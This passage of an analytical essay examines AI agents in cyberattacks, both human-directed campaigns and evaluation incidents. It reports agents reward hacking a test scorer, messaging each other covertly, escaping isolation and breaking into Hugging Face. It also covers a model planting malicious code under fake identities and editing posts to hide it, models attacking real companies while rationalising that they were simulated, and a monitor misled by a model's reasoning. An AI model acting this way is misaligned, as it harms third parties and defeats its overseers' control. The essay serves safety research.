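Google said that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses "without a human in the loop for the first time". This covers only the stages up to breaking in, although Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, took it to mean that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and keeping control of a hacked website, along with stolen data, but it is unclear whether a person or the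 system ran the scripts.

It is also unclear whether exploit_agent's exploits ever worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google did not establish that any of the system's exploits had produced the stolen data, and did not name the victims or say how many there were. Doubt is reasonable because non-working exploits are common. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two weaknesses in October, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online, many probably written by AI.

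Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. This suggests that the company does not think exploit_agent has already carried one out.

### Tools, agents and services

These attacks are relevant to an old disagreement about whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does nothing to make you follow it. In the restaurant story, a tool would list the places with a free table and leave the booking to you.

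In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that this arrangement would not last. A system that waits for a person at every step is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own, so competitors will remove the waiting. The operators of GTG-1002 removed most of it, keeping a few minutes of approval for every few hours of work. Whoever built exploit_agent seems to have removed the approval as well.

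Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could also take the form of a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited time and resources. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones. Together they could do whatever a single general system could, but, like an economy, the collection would not have to be one agent with one goal.

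Drexler meant this partly as reassurance. If he was right, people could have the benefits of very capable AI without building a machine that pursues large goals of its own. But he also listed empowering bad actors as a risk, and his account shows why the sceptic's argument offers so little protection from them. Suppose that one service decrypts messages, another maps networks and a third calculates trajectories, and that none has any information about what the others are for. An attack is still possible if something outside them divides the goal into tasks, carries the results from one service to the next, and decides what to do when a task fails.

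That something can be a person, an ordinary program or another model, and the recent attacks have used all of these:

| Attack | Who or what chose the targets | What joined the steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | The group's software and Claude, with people approving the main stages | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
| DeepSeek with Hermes Agent | The agent, after an initial task | The agent | No break-in |
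| Vapor Panda | People | Planning agents, with an operator at decision points | Nine confirmed intrusions |
| Schools and universities | People | A model on the attackers' server, after a manual break-in | Control of administrator accounts |
| exploit_agent | Probably the operator, who favoured French websites | Software, apparently in a fixed order | Stolen data that Google did not trace to its exploits |

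The software that links the steps of an attack can be very simple. SiliconANGLE describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built an autonomous framework from a programming chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The instructions directed the chatbot's search for weaknesses and passwords, and the chatbot fixed its own technical problems without an operator. Much of the plan was therefore in plain text files that anyone could copy.

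Splitting the work also hides it, as it did for the weapons developers in Yemen. Anthropic reports that each task in the GTG-1002 campaign looked legitimate on its own. But the company that runs the model can compare requests across sessions, and Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. No company can make that comparison when attackers run an open model on their own machines.

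Joining skills from outside passes on mistakes along with results. If one service outputs a made-up password, the next will try it and fail, and possibly neither can identify the error. GTG-1002 had people check the results to catch such mistakes. Vapor Panda's agents could test their findings against the victim's systems, but those tests create traffic that defenders can notice. Google's researchers say that frameworks such as ARTEX currently "trade stealth for velocity".

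### The reply that this is only misuse

Everything in these reports is consistent with the view that AI systems have no purposes of their own. Spies wanted government secrets and criminals wanted data, and both used the best software available. Claude would not have broken into a chemical company if nobody had entered the company's name. On this view, the cases are ordinary crime and espionage, and talk of autonomous AI attackers distracts from the people who ought to be caught. Drexler's services fit this view too, since their purpose also comes from whoever uses them.

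Critics can also point out that where agents clearly got results, people had picked the targets, handed over stolen keys or broken in by hand beforehand. The most independent agent, the one in the Langflow attack, achieved nothing. However, researchers learned about that agent and exploit_agent only because someone or something had left a server open, so these operations may be unusually careless. Better-run ones could be doing more without anyone knowing.

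The critics are right that people chose the goals. This supports, or at least doesn't count against, the claim that AI lacks purposes of its own, but it doesn't support the other three claims. A critic who used to say that AI could not link its skills, and now says that people were behind the linked attacks, is making a different argument. Under that argument, an attack needs only a person who wants one and has access to a suitable agent.

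How much that person has to contribute varies widely. In the Greek case, the operator chose the victim, supplied the keys and gave instructions along the way. The hacker who used DeepSeek set a task, and the agent decided by itself to attack n8n, chose the exploit and picked a hundred systems to sample. Nobody had assigned it these instrumental goals. The hacker still supplied the purpose, but didn't need to know that n8n existed.

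So the fact that people choose the goals is reassuring only to the extent that few of them choose harmful ones, or that others can stop those who do. In the past, many people with harmful goals lacked the skills to carry them out or could not afford to hire a team. Agents weaken that barrier even if they have no goals of their own. The misuse reply also covers only attacks that somebody requested, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being asked to.

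## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and other goals nobody assigned

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had given the agents a security test on other software, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give another in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove confidential information from their report.

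### The assigned task

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. Each task names a program and a weakness in it, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions told the agents to use only the named weakness and said they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

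From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to let them run for days. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they exploited weaknesses in its internal software to exchange messages and get online.

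The main message board began when an agent realized its task was hopeless and left a message asking other agents for ideas. The program threw away whatever the named weakness produced, so the weakness could never reveal the flag. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

### From the flag to the scorer

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. They did not think this was enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness.

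OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so an agent could have received a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool such a check. Some tried to replace the target program with an easier one, and others tried to alter the records of their own actions or tamper with the scoring. One agent with a very large budget became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

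This was reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure. But some agents risked their own scores to do it. An agent could leave behind a small program that would send information about how the scorer worked to the board when scoring began. The agent would have stopped running by then, so it could not use what the program found, and a fault in the program could make it fail its task. Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments and sometimes pressured reluctant ones.

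### How an outside company became a target

On 9 July the agent that had started the board came across a dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a related security test. The dataset's owner had restricted access, so the agent asked whether anyone had a login. The next day another agent found working login details that people had left exposed online.

On 11 July agents used these details and previously unknown weaknesses to get into Hugging Face's servers. Once they had a working method, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage took part, and the total reached about 700. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

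Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets so that they could pass the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
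|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for around 60 of the agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts were the main reason for around 30. These reasons are often hard to tell apart, since a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had graded that attempt.

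OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. But it also reports that in many cases agents kept working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they expected the scorer to check. This supports Wijk and colleagues' interpretation, because these agents had little reason to break into a company to find an answer they already had.

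The figures in the table are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, classified the reasoning, and the researchers did not have time to check its work in detail. They noticed that it tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The reasoning an agent writes down may also leave out some of what caused its actions. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something interesting.

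### The links between the goals

Put in order, the goals form a chain from the assigned task to the attack, but the evidence is better for some links than for others:

| Goal | Who set it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the flag through the named weakness | OpenAI | The instructions required it |
| Get a passing score by other means | The agents | Strong: they worked out flags without using the weakness and discussed how to disguise this |
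| Find out how the scorer works | The agents | Strong: they built programs to report on it and discussed the results |
| Get into Hugging Face | The agents | They certainly did this, but that they did it mainly to learn about the scorer is an interpretation |

The coordinating agent's behaviour supports that interpretation. It assigned other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in ExploitGym, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that valued access to Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to stop.

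It is also unclear whether the agents switched from pursuing the task to pursuing the score during the test. Reinforcement learning may already have made the model pursue high scores, whatever the instructions said. In that case, the agents were pursuing a passing score from the beginning, and completing the task was only one way to get it.

Few agents went through the whole chain. Many joined near the end, after reading other agents' messages, and adopted a goal that was already on the board. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Nobody at OpenAI had assigned the goal, but to the first agent it looked much like an assignment.

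The attack also bears on the claim about combining skills because, unlike in the earlier tests, nobody had told the agents what the combined task was. An agent working on a flaw in an unrelated program recognised that a dataset at another company might be useful, and others recognised that exposed login details could help them reach it. The system in the missile illustration would have to make the same kinds of connection.

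However, the number of agents made such a discovery more likely. If each agent independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a particular idea (a made-up figure), the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would have it is about 70 per cent, and with 10,000 agents it is almost certain. The other agents can then use the idea once it is on the message board. A model that usually misses a connection can therefore exploit it when many copies work and share what they find.

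### Office jobs in a simulated company

Smaller tests have also produced attacks that nobody requested. In March 2026, Irregular described experiments in a simulated company where agents did ordinary office work. In one, an agent that could not open a restricted document found a secret key in the system's code and used it to forge an administrator's access. The agent had been assigned to get information from the document, and it formed the instrumental goal of breaking into the system when the normal route failed.

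The prompts in these experiments often urged persistence. A user who tells an assistant that a report is urgent and that obstacles are no excuse hasn't asked for a break-in, but has discouraged the assistant from stopping. The experiments are therefore better evidence that agents can invent such means than that they would after a neutral request. Individual cases also don't show how often this happens.

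### An attack on an open-source project

A more serious case came from AISI's testing in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge on two cyber ranges. According to OpenAI, the prompt told the agents to break through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. It listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope.

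AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, Claude models had reached three real organisations because of a misconfiguration.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

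In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people by tampering with software they rely on. The agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, researched its maintainers, and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real harm.

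No instruction had mentioned the open-source project or told the agent to deceive anyone. But the runs were not independent, so nine out of 43 is not a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start an attack like this by itself. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity.

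Some of the prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI thinks these mistakes contributed to the agent leaving the scope, as the impossible tasks did at OpenAI. They cannot explain every case, because in some runs the agent left the scope even though it had all the information it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

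### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then tested for similar behaviour in a full simulation, where an attack could not reach any real system, again with the cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covers the results, which AISI published on 28 September. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none.

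These percentages depend on both willingness and ability, because a model has to attempt an attack and then succeed. If two models each attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but one succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and the other in nearly all of them, their completion rates would be about 6 and 30 per cent. That is close to the difference between the two OpenAI models. But ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also reports that Astra engaged in a wider range of unsanctioned activities, including creating fake identities, at a higher rate than the older models.

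AISI also tried to remove the ambiguity in the instructions by rewriting them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets on the internet after this change.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The reply can't have given Astra the idea, because Astra was asking about an attack that nobody had suggested. Someone who blames the instructions can still point out that "use your best judgement" is a poor answer to a request to attack a third party, and that a clear refusal might have prevented the attack.

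AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A model that treats everything around it as part of an exercise might attack targets it would otherwise leave alone.

### New goals or badly specified ones?

On one reading, the agents in these cases formed new instrumental goals. They had an assigned task, met an obstacle, and found a way around it that required attacking someone else. Cotra, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". If agents can do this in a test, they might do it elsewhere whenever an attack would help with their assigned work.

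A more modest reading is that the agents only followed badly specified objectives after people had loosened the safeguards. Testers switched off the filters, left a route to the outside world, and gave the agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in AISI's tests, given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. On this view, the incidents are strong evidence of careless testing but much weaker evidence of what the same models would do in ordinary use.

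The two readings overlap more than they seem to. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested, as a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that. But these are instrumental goals, so even if the commenter is right, the agents still formed them. The explanation rules out only something more mysterious, and it leaves open whether any of the goals were the system's own.

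"Badly specified" can also refer to the instructions or the training. ExploitGym's instructions clearly stated which weakness the agents could use. Many agents also recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part, but most carried on. One said it did so because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. So the Hugging Face attack was not a simple misunderstanding of the instructions.

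Training is a better explanation. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. In the first known message, sent on 12 May, an agent in training asked others for a missing file. That was almost two months before the July tests, so the impossible tasks in those tests can't have been the original cause of this behaviour, although they probably made it worse. OpenAI suspects that it grew out of training that taught agents to work together when they had permission.

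The safeguards also made a large difference. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) of the released ChatGPT. This is the best evidence for the deflationary reading, but it shows only that safeguards can suppress the behaviour. The model may still have the tendency, which could reappear wherever someone runs it without them.

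The simplest experiment that could help separate the readings would be to repeat the ExploitGym tests with the safeguards still off, but give the agents tasks they can solve and a way to report a broken task without losing marks. If the attacks disappeared, impossible tasks and a lack of alternatives would be enough to explain them. If agents still attacked outsiders because it was quicker, the deflationary reading would be much weaker. AISI took a step in this direction when it rewrote the instructions for Astra. Some attacks remained, which counts against the view that unclear scope was the whole problem.

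Researchers could also remove the reason for the attack while it is happening. In July, they could have told the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checked only the flag. If the agents wanted access to Hugging Face only as a means to complete their tasks, they should have submitted their flags and left. Agents that kept collecting login details would have had some other reason for wanting access. One possible reason is a wish to help the group, which some agents called the "collective". Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked those tasks for the group. An agent's score on its own task can't explain this behavior, but the behavior could be another result of training in teamwork.

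Other evidence would have to come from the training records. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. If the behaviour appeared only after training that rewarded similar cheating, better rewards might remove it. If it also appeared in models never rewarded for such cheating, it would look more like a general consequence of pursuing difficult goals, as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts.

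Wijk and colleagues could not investigate either question, because both were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. They also could not run the internal model themselves, and OpenAI has since quarantined it. Outside researchers could try some of these experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but it accounted for only about one in twenty of the agents in the attack.

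## Whether models understand the situation they are in

A sceptic may accept that agents can combine skills and keep to a goal, but still doubt that they understand their situation. Philosophers debated a version of this doubt long before language models existed, about machines that reasoned in formal logic.

### A robot, a battery and a bomb

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe in logic how a machine could plan, and encountered what they called the frame problem. Such a machine needs statements about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number and then makes a phone call. To prove that this would work, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write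 100,000 statements, nearly all of them specifying that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

Logicians later found much shorter ways to write this down. Philosophers used the name for the broader problem of how anyone picks out the few facts that matter without first going through all the others.

Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem in 1984 with a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this information but doesn't infer that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. Its designers then build R1D1, which checks the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their next robot, R2D1, can sort consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but the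 bomb goes off while it is still setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones.

R1 lacked context and still came out with the bomb, so a lack of context keeps an AI system harmless only if the system gets stuck thinking, as R1D1 and R2D1 did.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that no set of rules could capture relevance. A rule for choosing the relevant facts applies only in some situations, so the machine needs a second rule to identify the situation, a third to apply the second, and so on. He thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and years of practical habits shape what they notice, so they never start from a list of neutral facts. Someone who walks into a restaurant notices the empty table and not the number of ceiling tiles.

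### What language models changed

In a language model, training on huge amounts of text, rather than hand-written rules of relevance, sets the numbers that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. If you gave a current chatbot Dennett's story without the ending, it would very probably tell you to take the bomb off the wagon first, and it wouldn't mention the colour of the walls. Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but anyone who concluded from his work that computers would never handle everyday situations was wrong, at least about situations described in words.

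Dreyfus also thought that networks that learn from examples might generalise in ways no person would, because they don't share our bodies and needs. He and his brother Stuart told a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to spot tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken on a day with different light, and the network had learned to recognise the light.

His defenders make a similar point about newer systems. Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher of science, argued in 2020 that computers will not have general intelligence like ours because they are not in the world, meaning they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act in it. In a 2019 book, Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, which computers do very well, from judgement, which requires being answerable to the world and not only to representations of it.

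Both wrote before ChatGPT, and agents now act in the world to some extent. But good answers about Dennett's story don't refute them. A model could give the right answer because text about bombs usually continues that way, and still be unable to tell a real bomb from a description of one. Researchers can check whether agents can tell a real situation from an imitation, and in 2026 several AI companies did so by accident.

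### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises built by Irregular, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a flag. Their instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope and said that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up meant that they did.

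In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. On 9 September it published a much longer analysis, in which it added a fourth incident and withdrew some of its July account. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. For the new analysis, the researchers went back to chosen points in the records, changed some of the evidence the model saw, and let it continue many times.

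Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it came across a real company with almost the same name. It noted in its reasoning that the website was real, but attacked it anyway, downloading user records and deleting an account. When the researchers interrupted replays to question the model, it said the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that it had permission to be there 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. Without being asked, it questioned its permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

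So Opus 4.7 could work out that it should stop, but hardly ever did so unprompted. It resembles R1, which knew that the bomb was on the wagon. The replays also show which facts made a difference:

| Evidence added to the record | Only read pages or data (%) | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0 | 16.7 |
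| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| A note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0 | 0 |

More evidence that the company was real changed almost nothing, since the model had already accepted that. Evidence about permission changed a great deal.

Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. It read that an employee of its fictional target regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name, but needed an email address to open an account. It took hundreds of actions looking for a phone number to register an email address, at one point trying to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number, and eventually found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all scanners run by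 security companies. The model used login details from one of them to get into that company's database.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated. From then on, it explained away nearly every sign that the internet was real. When the scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

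The researchers later showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair because the copies did not see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement could have led the original model to discount evidence that the systems were real.

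A false instruction doesn't explain everything. The researchers replayed the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent without the added evidence, but it acted outside its test environment about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. It gave up that route completely only when a line in the results stated that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

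The record therefore doesn't establish whether Mythos 5 took its target to be real or simulated. It acted much the same when it wrote that the target was simulated as when it wrote that the target might be real. Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal activity and found weak signs of doubts that the model had not written down. The company treats these signs as inconclusive.

The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then found that it could reach the internet and used about 50,000 tokens considering whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It assumed the neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Several hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking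 it.

In July this looked like the most encouraging case, and Anthropic thought it might be a sign that more advanced models respond better. The replays make it look more like luck. When restarted from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It never did so when the researchers replaced the company's name with a made-up one, and always did when they wrote into its reasoning that the company was real.

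The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times. Meanwhile, it broke into an outsider's machine, which it described as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that it was attacking someone unconnected with the test in only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages.

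Much less is known about the other companies' incidents. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's August statement that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites unnamed sources who said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the third party's internal systems. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague". None of these accounts indicates what the model took the hacked company to be, so the case can't support either side.

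Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into the systems of three real companies during a test in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), it guessed a password in one run and used login details from public repositories in the other two. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* explains that in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini had mistaken the sites for part of the test. Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* also quotes her as saying that the model stopped in all three cases.

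If that is right, Gemini did better than the Claude models, although it noticed only after it had got in. Google concluded that this was not misalignment. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, thought Google had ruled out a more serious problem too quickly. Her caution seems reasonable, because Google's account is a company's short summary of what its model believed, and Anthropic revised a similar summary after six weeks of further work.

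The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem with how the tests were supplied rather than four separate failures by models, since the same partner built all the exercises and the models had false information about them. This is a good explanation of how the models came to be on the internet, but a weaker one of what Opus 4.7 did after it noticed that the company was real.

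### Recognising a test

Before these incidents, researchers had worried more about the opposite problem, that a model able to tell when it is in a test might behave well there and worse elsewhere. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the share of answers in which a model wrote about being tested had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one OpenAI training run. The model took more covert actions against its instructions when they removed such remarks from its reasoning, and fewer when they added them.

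Another 2025 study, by Joe Needham and colleagues, gave models a mix of records from tests and real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In other words, given a random test record and a random real one, the model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. People scored 0.92. The question remains open for newer models. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, recommended a deeper investigation of the model's awareness of being evaluated.

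A high rate of such remarks during tests doesn't by itself show that a model recognises tests, because a model that called everything a test would be right in every test. Measuring recognition also requires knowing how often the model says the same thing in real situations. The Mythos 5 incident provides a rare figure for this. The model was acting on the real internet, but its reasoning described 72 per cent of the results of its actions as part of a simulation.

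Anthropic suggests that training may be partly responsible. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may lean towards thinking it is in one whenever it is unsure. Suppose, for example, that 999 of every 1,000 situations in training were simulated, and the model now sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should still put the chance that the internet is real at only about 2 per cent. Two more independent signs of the same strength should raise that to 89 per cent. Mythos 5 saw far more than three signs in nearly 1,900 actions, so even a reasonable starting assumption can't justify its error for long. The theory of a perfect replica makes the error easier to sustain, because such a replica would produce all the same signs.

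After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software, in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't predict how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

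In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written that something about the situation was fake, and this time it was correct. That makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that attacks a fake company may have noticed that it was fake, and researchers can't safely let a model attack real ones.

### Knowing enough to stop

To break into a network, an agent has to know which machines respond, what software they run and which passwords work. To recognize that it should stop, it has to know who owns the machines, whether anyone gave permission and who would be hurt. An agent can know most of the technical facts and almost none of the others. Mythos 5 found out which email providers PyPI had blocked, but never systematically tested whether it was dealing with the real PyPI, because its assigned goal gave it a reason to check only the email providers.

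Sceptics are right that poor understanding can spoil a plan. None of these attacks on outsiders seems to have brought a model closer to its flag. A real company had no reason to store the answer to an exercise about a fictional one, so Opus 4.7 and the internal research model wasted the hours they spent on outsiders. To carry out a deliberate scheme against a well-defended target, a model would need to understand the world better than one that mistakes the real internet for a copy.

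But the models did not need an accurate picture of their situation to cause harm. Dray Agha of the security company Huntress, quoted in Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* (2026), compared these systems to "a very capable, literal-minded intern" who breaks the law to finish a spreadsheet faster. The comparison is a good answer to fears of a malicious, self-aware AI. It is less reassuring about safety, because most companies would consider such an intern too risky to trust with their passwords.

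The replays come close to a direct test of the assumption that missing context makes a system safer. The researchers kept each model the same and changed only what it could learn about its situation. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays when nothing indicated that it lacked permission, and in none when the operator said so. The internal research model always backed off when it stated in its reasoning that the company was real, and never when it stated that the internet was simulated. At these points, these models did more harm when they had less context. But the replays began in the middle of attacks, so they can't show how often a model with the right information would have started one.

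A model can have the relevant fact in its context window and still not act on it. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also went ahead after writing that it was off limits. This kind of failure is much closer to Dreyfus's worry than a lack of information would be.

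A model's misreading of its situation can also weaken the safeguards around it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, itself based on a language model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

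A model also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times before its budget ran out. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, the model used it in every replay that started at the point where it found its target missing. In replays that started later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

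## Whether a machine can have purposes of its own

People set the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A critic can therefore deny that the agents had any purpose of their own, even while accepting that they combined their skills, kept going for days and found a target nobody had suggested. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, defended this view in a December 2025 paper.

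### Mueller's argument

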